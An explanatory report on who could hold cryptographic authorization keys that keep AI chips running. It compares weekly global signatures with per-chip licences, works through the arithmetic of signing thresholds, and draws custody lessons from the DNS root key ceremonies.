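# Which institutions could hold the authorization keys for the world's AI chips

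## What an authorization key for AI chips does, and who has been proposed to hold one

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized processors called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Since about 2024, researchers have published designs for AI chips that stop working unless an outside institution, called a signer, keeps renewing their permission to run. The signer would hold an authorization key and decide whether to use it. The key is a secret number that lets the signer sign short digital messages in a way nobody else can imitate. Each signed message is a licence that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work.

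Some designs would make smuggled chips worthless, some would enforce a treaty, and some would let the world halt AI development in an emergency. They all act on chips because computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and inspectors can count the calculations. No worldwide scheme of this kind exists, so who should hold the keys is still undecided.

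### How a signature keeps a chip running

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one number, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. The owner produces a signature by running a standard calculation on a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can run a second calculation to check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key with today's computers.

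The manufacturer builds a public key into the chip to check the signatures on licences, and the signer keeps the matching private key, here called the authorization key. An owner who takes the chip apart therefore won't find what they need to forge a licence. But the chip can check only which key signed a licence, so it would also accept one that the signer issued under threat or one from a thief who had copied the key.

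Petrie (2025) describes how authorization would work in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The chip keeps a count of the operations it may still perform and halts when the count reaches zero. To get more, the chip generates a nonce, a random number used only once, which the owner passes to the signer. If the signer agrees, it signs a licence valid only for that nonce and sends it back. The chip checks the signature with its built-in public key and, if the signature is valid, raises the count. With several signers, a rule such as "3 of 3" or "2 of 3" would set how many valid signatures the chip needs.

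Petrie designs the chip to halt by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A signer therefore stops chips by not signing. The chips stop whatever the reason for a missing signature, so accident, coercion or abuse can cause an unwanted stop. The opposite error is a failed pause, in which signers keep signing when they should have refused.

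### Buterin's weekly signature

The best-known proposal to use authorization keys for a worldwide pause comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In his essay *d/acc* (January 2025), he considered what regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. His first choice was legal liability, preferably for the users of AI. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, because he thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

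Under his scheme, manufacturers would fit new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, with a trusted chip. The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from all three of a group of "major international bodies", at least one of them not affiliated with a military. The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. The hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, which would make it hard to give them privately to a favoured user.

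Buterin does not name a specific body. He also does not say what would count as affiliation with a military, which is a gap because most international bodies answer to governments that have armies.

He wants a signature that works for everyone or for no one because it leaves little room for exemptions. He regards militaries as the most likely source of a catastrophic superintelligence, and he expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. Developers would lose almost nothing until a crisis came, and the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. He concedes that the scheme is a stopgap, because a laptop in five years will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer now.

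The signature either lets a chip run or doesn't, so the 90–99% figure does not mean that each chip would be slowed by that much. The remaining 1–10% is computing power that the scheme doesn't cover, such as consumer machines. Older data-centre chips without the mechanism would also keep running, so a pause could remove nine-tenths of the world's computing power only once chips with the mechanism supplied at least that much of it.

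### One signature for every chip, or one licence for each

Offline licensing, a slightly older idea, uses the same cryptography but gives each chip its own permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared this to the product licences that unlock commercial software. It identified enforcing American export controls as the most promising early use.

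In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposes that such a licence would contain the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and the number of clock cycles it permits. The chip accepts the licence only if the identity number is its own, the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, and the signature matches the regulator's public key. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under a week.

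*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that the chip needs a meter to count its work and a throttle to slow or stop it when the allowance runs out. The paper cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock functions on Intel hardware.

A global signature is valid for every chip at once, so the signer decides each week only whether the world's AI chips should run, and cannot punish a company or spare an ally. With a per-chip licence, the signer decides about each chip separately, and in Petrie's design the application could ask for the owner's details, the location and the purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would let the authority deny renewal if a chip moved to a prohibited jurisdiction, had links to a barred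 actor or fell under a new export rule.

This discretion makes per-chip licences useful against smuggling. A global signature doesn't help, because a smuggled chip can use the same signature as every other chip. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that device-specific licences would give a government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. One remedy they suggest is to let a chip run on a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would require all of those states to refuse a licence.

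The pressure on the signer would probably differ too. Refusing a global signature would halt everyone's chips, including those of a government's own allies, so few governments would ask for it as a favour. Withholding licences from one company does little harm to anyone else, so a per-chip signer should expect requests to do it, perhaps first from the state where it has its offices. A global signer's only sanction is so disruptive that it may never use it, so it is more likely to fail to pause when it should than to pause when it shouldn't.

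The two forms also cannot simply share a chip design. A nonce ties a licence to the chip that generated the nonce, so it cannot be used with a single signature for all chips. Stopping owners from reusing last week's signature requires something else, such as a clock they cannot set back or a protected record of the signatures a chip has already used. With the record alone, an owner could keep chips idle and save their unused signatures for a pause. Petrie noticed the same danger with per-chip licences and suggested that regulators demand proof of use before issuing more. A signer that publishes one signature for the whole world cannot impose that condition. Buterin's essay does not discuss this.

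### How far the hardware has got

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Ansari put hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing on the third step, "requires R&D", which means they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gave the lowest rating, speculative, to control by several parties who must all sign before a training run starts. "No prototype exists", Ansari writes, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers or what to do when one fails to respond. Any scheme with more than one signer needs answers to these questions.

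Licensing by amount of work requires on-chip metering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that chips with the mechanism would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. On those figures, work that began in the spring of 2026 would put enough of these chips in use between late 2031 and 2034. In 2024, Petrie had hoped that an update to the built-in software of existing chips might make licensing possible within a year, though with weaker protection against physical attack.

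The switch that an authorization key would control looks like the easier part of the system. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways of slowing a chip by restricting its memory system. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level lowered performance by up to 80% and required negligible added circuitry. They used a simulator of an Nvidia chip and have not built the mechanism in silicon. They note that a trusted outside authority could trigger the throttling if the chip validates the trigger cryptographically, but their experiments cover only the throttling.

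On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, announced closer oversight of where customers deploy its products. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips will have to prove where the hardware is. This location check is a weaker control than requiring a licence for the chips to run.

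Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, and better engineering would not remove it. Many states will refuse to let a single authority hold the power to disable their chips. Researchers have suggested dividing that power among several jurisdictions, but nobody has designed the arrangement in detail.

### Whom the proposals name

The technical literature mostly names types of keyholder and discusses the choice only briefly. CNAS mentions the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie's 2024 design leaves the choice open, but Petrie advises against chipmakers, who have a conflict of interest because refusing a licence brings them bad publicity. They could still distribute licences signed by a regulator. In a 2025 footnote, Petrie suggests either domestic regulators or countries that belong to an international agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise suggest a national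 regulator or a treaty body.

Work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) covers the politics in more depth. A flexHEG is a proposed sealed processor that enforces agreed rules on an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows for anyone from the chip's owner "up to a quorum of states" to set the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers, who would have to sign any change to the rules, to be major states or groups of states, because each major state would want a veto over rules that others might turn against it. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

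*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) says that whoever holds the signing key is the governance authority, and calls custody of the key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". It suggests that the holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent (a third party that keeps the key on behalf of others), or a group of stakeholder representatives of whom a minimum number must sign. The paper models a single AI agent with a definable community around it and excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, so these candidates may not suit a worldwide pause, though the point about custody surely applies.

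None of these works picks an existing institution and asks whether it would make a good signer.

### Four tests for a signer

The objections so far suggest four things to ask of any candidate.

An institution is independent if it can sign, or refuse to sign, against the wishes of those who fund, appoint or host it. The evidence for this is who can dismiss its leaders, who funds it, what its host state can legally order it to do, and whether it earns anything from chips or AI. A past decision against a major funder is stronger evidence than a guarantee in a charter.

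The signer's first technical task is to keep the key safe. According to Petrie, a thief who obtains the key can issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroys every copy disables the chips permanently. The signer has to prevent both and still meet every signing deadline, of which there are 52 a year in Buterin's scheme. Years of running signing keys that others depend on, with outside audits and an honest log of failures, would be good evidence that it can. The signer must also know when to refuse, which requires expertise in AI or a reliable source of advice. Published evaluations of advanced models would be a sign that it has one or the other.

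A signer is geographically balanced if the states whose chips would halt without its authorization have reason to regard it as partly theirs. A long list of members shows little by itself, and it matters more who votes, who holds a veto, which countries the senior staff come from and where the keys are physically kept. The United States and China build most of the leading AI models, so a body that excludes either has a weakness that wide membership elsewhere will not make up for.

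Past conduct means what an institution did in a comparable role when it had something to lose by doing the job properly. Relevant incidents include withholding a service for political ends, giving way to pressure and hiding a breach. Even unproved suspicions matter, because they give other governments a reason to be wary of security designs from the same source. Aarne and Petrie, for example, recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A newly created body has no record, so the nearest substitute is the conduct of the governments or organizations that set it up.

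## How the signing rule decides what each signer must be trusted with

Suppose three institutions hold authorization keys. If the signing rule is 3 of 3, the chips run only while all three sign, so any one signer can stop them. If the rule is 1 of 3, any one signer can keep them running, even if the other two refuse to sign. Under 2 of 3, it takes two signers to do either. More generally, when chips need k signatures out of n, it takes k signers to keep them running and n − k + 1 to stop them.

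How much a candidate's weakness matters therefore depends on the signing rule. An institution that a government could bully into withholding its signature is a serious danger under 3 of 3 but almost harmless under 1 of 3. An institution that would never dare to refuse makes a pause impossible under 1 of 3, because its signature alone is enough, but it is tolerable under 3 of 3 if at least one of the others would refuse.

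The signing rule determines how many keys a thief must steal and how many a saboteur must destroy. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate, so that a thief with one key cannot issue licences. But under a 3-of-3 rule, where all three signers must approve, a saboteur can stop the chips by destroying every copy of one key.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed sharing control over computing power in this way, with digital "votes" and "vetoes" over risky training runs. Its precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that several authorized people must open together. The comparison is imperfect because requiring unanimity is riskier for chips. Chips that halt by mistake take down every service that depends on them, whereas a weapon that stays locked by mistake does little harm in peacetime.

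### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each of three signers has a 2% chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature. In a crisis, when it ought to refuse, each has a 50% chance of signing. The signers fail independently.

| Signing rule | Unwanted stop, per year | Failed pause, per crisis |
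|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% | 0.5³ = 12.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% | 3 × 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 50% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.02³ = 0.0008% | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% |

The two columns measure different kinds of risk. The risk of an unwanted stop recurs every year, and under 3 of 3 it adds up to about 45% over a decade, while a pause can fail only if there is a crisis. Someone who thinks a failed pause could be catastrophic may still prefer 3 of 3, as Buterin does in *d/acc*. The 2 of 3 figure for unwanted stops is somewhat too high, because it counts two lapses in the same year as a stop even if they happen months apart.

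A single signer, like the central authority that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, would have a 2% chance of an unwanted stop and a 50% chance of a failed pause. Adding two more signers and requiring 2 of 3 to sign would prevent most unwanted stops but leave the chance of a failed pause at 50%, because each signer is as likely to sign wrongly as to refuse. If each signer wrongly signed only 20% of the time, the 2 of 3 rule would lower the chance of a failed pause from 20% to about 10%, but if each did so 80% of the time, it would raise the chance from 80% to about 90%. A majority rule amplifies whatever the signers tend to do, so it is a good choice only if most of them would probably refuse when they should.

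*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) does a similar calculation for rollups, systems that process transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain. When a rollup's software fails, the members of its security council can sign to override it. Buterin assumes that each member has a 10% chance of being "broken". A broken member signs the wrong thing and fails to sign the right one. Under a 4 of 7 rule, there is a 0.27% chance that broken members can force a wrong decision and the same chance that they can block a right one. Under 6 of 8, the chance that they can force a wrong decision falls to 0.002%, but the chance that they can block a right one rises to 3.8%, which makes blocking roughly 1,600 times as likely as forcing.

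### When two signers answer to one government

Suppose one government directs two of the three signers, so that those two always act alike. Under 3 of 3, the chance of a failed pause doubles to 25%, because the three signatures now depend on only two independent decisions. Under 2 of 3, the remaining signer no longer affects the outcome, so the chance of an unwanted stop rises from 0.12% to 2% a year, the same as with a single signer.

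This still assumes that the government is no keener to sign than the other signers. Suppose instead that it is racing to build more powerful AI and would sign 90% of the time in a crisis. The pause would then fail 45% of the time under 3 of 3, since the independent signer could still refuse, and 90% of the time under 2 of 3.

The chips cannot detect whether two signers are under common control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes sample code for checking several signatures. The code skips a second signature from the same signer, but it would count two agencies under one minister as two signers because each has its own key.

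Control can be milder than an order. Two signers that depend on the same funder may both hesitate to offend it, and signers with offices in the same country are subject to the same courts and emergency laws. Aarne and Petrie considered splitting a state's votes among several representatives who could vote differently, but expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

A shared veto can also leave fewer independent decision-makers than keys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, places a technical body under an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Either state could veto the technical body's decisions. Even if that body kept three keys in offices on three continents, at most two independent decision-makers would control them.

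A state with a veto can stop the chips if the signer needs a vote to sign, but can keep them running if the signer needs a vote to refuse. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions over nuclear weapons. A signer that needed the Council's approval before refusing would give those states the same protection for their chips, and adding a second signer with the same obligation would not remove it.

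Buterin admits that real council members are not independent, since they may collude, or the same threat or hack may compromise several of them. The rollup standard he discusses therefore requires that enough members to block a decision come from outside the main organization. If six of eight members must approve a decision, at least three must be outsiders. He calls this protection "far from perfect".

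Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, AI chips would run only while all three signers approved, so any one signer could force a pause. The condition in *d/acc* that at least one signer be unaffiliated with a military would therefore ensure that a non-military signer could stop the chips. If somebody later relaxed the rule to 2 of 3 to avoid unwanted stops, a pause would require two signers to refuse. The condition would then be useless, because two military-affiliated signers could keep the chips running by themselves.

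### Who must agree to change the rules

Aarne and Petrie have probably thought hardest about these choices, mainly for changes to the rules that a flexHEG enforces, such as a limit on the size of training runs. They would require every approver to sign, so that new rules reflect real international consensus about a risk and it is hard for one group to use the chips for its own political ends. They concede that the approver most willing to take risks then decides how cautious the whole system is, and that agreement takes longer with more approvers.

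Requiring every signer's approval for chips to run lets any one signer halt them, whereas requiring it for a new restriction lets any one signer block the restriction and keep the existing rules. If three signers each independently had a 50% chance of backing a restriction that the world needed, it would pass only 12.5% of the time.

Aarne and Petrie would also make each update expire, for example after three months, and a chip with an expired update would lock down. Otherwise an owner who disliked the new rules could just never install the update. The first versions might last only a month, so that approvers could quickly fix any bugs.

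But expiry also lets any approver stop the chips by refusing to sign the next update and waiting for the current one to run out. Aarne and Petrie worry that approvers could use this power to extract excessive concessions. They seem most troubled by the possibility that an approver that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's.

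One proposed solution is to let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. With three approvers, if a majority is enough, chips would need three signatures to adopt new rules but only two to keep running under the current ones.

If the threshold is low, an approver can use the extension to cheat. All the approvers might sign a stricter update, and one of them might then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists. Raising the threshold makes this harder but makes it easier to withhold extensions as leverage. With three approvers and a majority rule, two of them can refuse every extension until the third gives in to their demands.

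Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences against secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version they are running, though a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver's key could sit inside a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. The details matter because it is hard to prove that an approver has not signed something. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature is itself proof of signing, but proving its absence would probably take evidence from every device that holds the approver's key.

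Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, there is a case for letting it proceed only with the consent of all the major parties. In one version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They expect this power, without being used regularly, to give states that have fallen behind some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A leading state would probably call that extortion, so its willingness to accept such a rule may depend on how sure it is of staying ahead.

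A veto could be less frightening if chips without a current update dropped to a restricted mode that still allowed small-scale computing or models already approved as safe. This would limit what any signer could take away from users. The restricted mode would be hard to build into early versions, and Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could force owners to repair a security flaw in it, because it would always be available.

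### Seats for small states, votes for companies

If only powerful states are approvers, smaller ones have little reason to cooperate. The collective seat that Aarne and Petrie offer them would give them a stake, but the group would then need its own voting rule. Requiring unanimity would give each member a veto over rules for the whole world, while majority voting could let the seat approve a rule that some of its members opposed.

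The main alternative is to drop individual vetoes and let a majority or supermajority of votes change the rules, with some states holding more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A company that sells or uses AI chips would then vote on restrictions that could cost it money.

The danger Aarne and Petrie stress most is collusion against a major state that lacks the votes to block a proposal. The others could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to force it to share technology. They say that when k of n votes can pass a rule, a state needs n − k votes to protect itself, but it needs one more than that. If seven votes out of ten can pass a rule, a state with three votes cannot stop the other seven, so it needs four.

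They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block decisions, which would in effect restore the veto. But they also see an argument against a veto, since a supermajority that can overrule any one state is a check on concentrated power. States might agree to this if they were unsure enough about which of them would be overruled.

### Letting any one state license a chip

The same choice arises with licences to operate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions licences that all or most of a group of governments must sign. It also mentions licences that any one government in the group can issue, which Aarne and Petrie suggest as a safeguard against abuse.

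The drawback of the any-one rule is that the pause fails 87.5% of the time in the example (bottom row of the table). The example assumes that signers decide by coin toss. The real failure rate would probably be higher, because the state whose companies most want to keep going is the most likely to sign, and its signature is enough. A smuggler would likewise need only one friendly government. The rule protects users well against arbitrary shutdown, but it can deliver a worldwide pause only if every state with a key wants one.

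### Using more than one threshold

A scheme could set different thresholds for different decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Updates that change who may sign, or how many signatures future updates need, should probably have the highest threshold, since signers who can pass one can also change the other thresholds.

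Some rollups already treat stopping and restarting differently. *Stage 1 requirements update*, a forum post on the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, describes how the rollup Scroll lets a minority of its security council lift a pause, and only a majority can keep the system stopped for good. The post also mentions a simpler option, a pause that expires by itself.

Chip designers could borrow the idea by requiring 3 of 3 signatures in normal times and 2 of 3 once the chips had been halted for a month. The chips would need a clock that their owners could not tamper with. On the invented figures, the chance of one signer causing a stop would still be 5.9% each year, but one signer could not make the stop last longer than a month by itself. But the chance of getting a pause that lasted beyond the first month would fall from 87.5% to 50%, and the pause Buterin has in mind would last one to two years.

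## What it takes to keep a key safe and sign on time

Whatever the signing rule, keeping a key safe and meeting every deadline gets harder the more often the key has to sign.

### From 52 signatures a year to two billion a day

Per-chip licences can need far more signatures than the 52 a year of a weekly global signature. The number can be especially high in Petrie's 2025 design, which puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks on each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own nonce, licence and allowance. To use a chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

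The signer has to issue licences at a high rate, because every block needs its own. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day. That makes 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and 3.65 trillion over five years. The paper gives the five-year total as 36 trillion, about ten times the figure these assumptions give. Petrie uses the total only to show that two random nonces will almost never match, and the error doesn't change that conclusion.

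| Scheme, for a million chips | Signatures per year | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly global signature | 52 | 1 a week |
| One licence per chip per week | 52 million | 1.7 a second |
| Two licences per security block per day | 730 billion | 23,000 a second |

People can gather to use a key that signs 52 times a year and keep it offline the rest of the time, but 23,000 signatures a second require computers to sign automatically, day and night, with a key that can be reached over a network. Demand would also come in bursts, because a block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10 million new licences before it could do anything.

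Either kind of signer would keep its key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key. An HSM makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to it may be able to get licences signed without copying the key. Such keys are more likely to be compromised from outside than physically stolen, according to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post about certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. The post recommends splitting the work between two programs. One decides whether a request qualifies, and the other, which has access to the key, checks the evidence again before signing. A per-chip signer would need a similar safeguard, while a weekly signer can mostly avoid the problem by keeping its key offline.

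### A key's life at the root of the domain name system

The closest working model for a weekly signer is the custody of the root key of the domain name system, the directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Many computers that look up names check a chain of signatures that starts with this key, and their lookups would fail if fresh signatures stopped coming. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, looks after the key through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) function.

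IANA uses the key only at key ceremonies, which are scripted and witnessed. It normally holds one every three months, in either El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. It streams each ceremony live and publishes the script and video.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the steps for creating a key. Staff generate the key inside an HSM and announce its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the key, so that witnesses can recognize the same key later. They make two encrypted backups for each site and load the key into the other HSMs in the building. Couriers take the other site's backups there in tamper-evident bags. The couriers should not travel as a group, and all of them check the bags on arrival.

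After that, IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people, in four roles, for each use of the key. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and another opens the safe that holds the deposit boxes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then unlock their boxes with their own metal keys and take out the cards that activate an HSM. The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who are not affiliated with ICANN, and no contract obliges them to attend.

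IANA designed these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to collude is below one in a million. With the minimum of two people for each staff post, the chance is about one in 3 million. But this assumes that one person's dishonesty doesn't make another's more likely. If an employer or a government could order all the staff to cooperate, the crypto officers would be the only remaining safeguard, and the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about one in 270. So it matters a good deal who employs the people who hold an AI chip signer's safe combinations.

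The backups are useless without a master key, which IANA has split among seven other volunteers, any five of whom can rebuild it. They keep their shares in places such as bank deposit boxes and prove once a year that they still have them. The key would survive the loss of one site or two shares.

At each ceremony, the root key signs the working keys that Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the directory from day to day. As CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains, Verisign sends its request a month or two before the ceremony, which covers a quarter divided into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own signature. Four ceremonies a year therefore produce 36 signatures, so Buterin's 52 would not be a large increase. IANA has to hold the ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter starts.

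An AI chip signer could copy this by making 13 weekly signatures at a quarterly ceremony, locking them away and releasing one each week. This would not work with Petrie's licences, because each one needs a fresh nonce from the chip. The stored signatures would need nearly as much protection as the key, though a thief who took them would gain at most 13 weeks of running time. The signer would also have to hold each signature until it was due. If it gave chip owners the whole quarter's signatures at once, which is how Verisign receives its own, it could not call a pause until the quarter ended.

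Cameras and logs record everyone who enters the secure areas, and outside auditors review compliance. IANA bars auditors from holding any of the roles that control the key, and bars anyone with a role in accessing the root key from having a role in accessing Verisign's key. It repeats background checks at least every five years. Unmitigated Risk is sceptical of audits in this field because the auditors are usually accountants, and they sample evidence provided by the organization that pays them. Public video partly makes up for this at a ceremony, where viewers can see what happens, but it would do little for a machine that signs 23,000 licences a second.

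### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, a lock failed during routine replacement work and one of the safes would not open. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, says in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days. Davies had previously considered this only as a worst-case scenario. The ceremony took place on 15 February, three days late, and The Register (2020) reports that it was the first delay in ten years.

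The ceremony went ahead because three crypto officers could stay in California for the extra days. *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of them and published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, credits the slack in the schedule. The signatures were for the quarter beginning on 1 April, so IANA still had more than six weeks left. It also had a replica site in Virginia, which *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) named as a possible fallback. With the same delay, a signer that produced each weekly signature only a day or two before the deadline would have missed it.

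The pandemic was harder to plan around because it kept the volunteers from travelling to either site. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes a reduced team of seven people on site for the ceremony on 23 April, with the crypto officers watching by video. Four crypto officers had given ICANN staff the means to open their boxes. The metal keys travelled by FedEx in numbered tamper-evident bags, according to slides by Japan's domain registry, JPRS (2020). IANA also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony until early 2021.

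This was a sensible response, and IANA carried it out in public with the approval of ICANN's board. But three crypto officers' cards are enough to activate an HSM, so for a while ICANN's own staff could have used the root key with no outsider in the room. Outsiders could check the staff's work only by watching a video. An AI chip signer would need to decide in advance who may relax its rules in an emergency, because someone could claim an emergency to get around the outsiders.

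Davies asked afterwards whether both sites should remain in the United States. More locations might make it easier to hold ceremonies, but each is expensive and gives attackers another place to attack. With more sites, each one also stands idle for longer between ceremonies, which leaves more time for tampering. A scheme with three signers on different continents would already have some geographic spread, but each signer would still need a second site, because a 3-of-3 scheme requires all three to sign.

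### How cryptographers lost an election to a missing key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, held an online election in 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the system required all three parts so no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or fix the outcome. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association had to run the election again.

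Graham Turner, of the technology news site Digit, reports that the association then adopted a 2-of-3 rule for its keys and clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned, and the association replaced him for the rerun. Three leading cryptographers could not reliably keep three keys for one election, so it would be rash to assume that three international bodies could do it for many years without elaborate procedures.

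The new rule suits an election better than it would suit AI chips. Two trustees can now collude, which the society evidently considers a smaller risk than another lost key. For chips, going from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 would also mean that no single signer could force a pause. A chip scheme could instead guard against lost keys by keeping 3 of 3 and requiring each signer to split the backup of its own key, as IANA does with its five-of-seven rule. The chips would still need signatures from all three institutions, but no single person's mistake could lose a key.

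Losing a key is also more serious for a signer than for a society running an election, because the society can repeat the election, but the signer cannot replace the key if the matching public key is fixed in the chips.

### The odds of a missed deadline

Suppose each of three signers has a 0.1% chance per week of missing a signature for any reason, or about one missed week in 19 years. Under 3 of 3, all three must sign every week, which makes 156 signatures a year. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. For the risk of a stop to be 1% a year, each signer could miss only about one week in 300 years.

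No institution's record could show that it is this reliable. IANA held 40 ceremonies in its first ten years or so, and the signatures were ready in time even after the safe jammed. Forty successes are encouraging but compatible with a failure rate of several per cent per ceremony.

A grace period would help more than better locks. If each signature lasted two weeks instead of one, the chips would stop only when the same signer missed two weeks in a row. If misses are independent, the yearly risk of a stop falls from 14% to about 0.016%. Requiring only two of three signatures would reduce the risk by the same amount, but a grace period leaves every signer able to force a pause. Root key signatures already work this way, with each valid for 21 days although its slot lasts about ten.

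It is too optimistic to assume that missed weeks are independent, because whatever makes a signer miss one week may well last into the next. Two weeks would have covered the jammed safe but not the pandemic, when IANA needed months of signatures made in advance. An AI chip signer could keep a similar reserve locked away, with a rule that nobody may release it to get around a deliberate refusal to sign.

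A grace period also delays a pause. If signatures are valid for three weeks, chips could keep running for up to three weeks after the last signature. That delay hardly matters to a pause of one or two years unless the danger comes from something already running, such as a nearly finished training run.

Per-chip licences leave less room for delay. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or send licences by satellite or on physical storage devices. But a block loses its allowance when the power goes off, so a chip that has just restarted needs a new licence, however long the last one was valid.

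### Keys fixed in silicon

The root key was changed for the second time on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of effects on some systems. IANA had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in the directory in January 2025, so computers had 21 months to add it to their trusted keys. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal from the directory for 22 March. The procedure is then to keep a retired key for at least 30 days before destroying it. Old equipment needs careful disposal too, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* lists the destruction of two HSMs among the objectives of the August 2026 ceremony.

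Even with this much planning, key replacements run late. The aim was to replace the key about every five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but the keys of 2010 and 2017 each signed for eight. The pandemic disrupted one attempt. IANA then generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM model had reached the end of its life, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group. A signer therefore depends on its equipment suppliers as well as its own staff.

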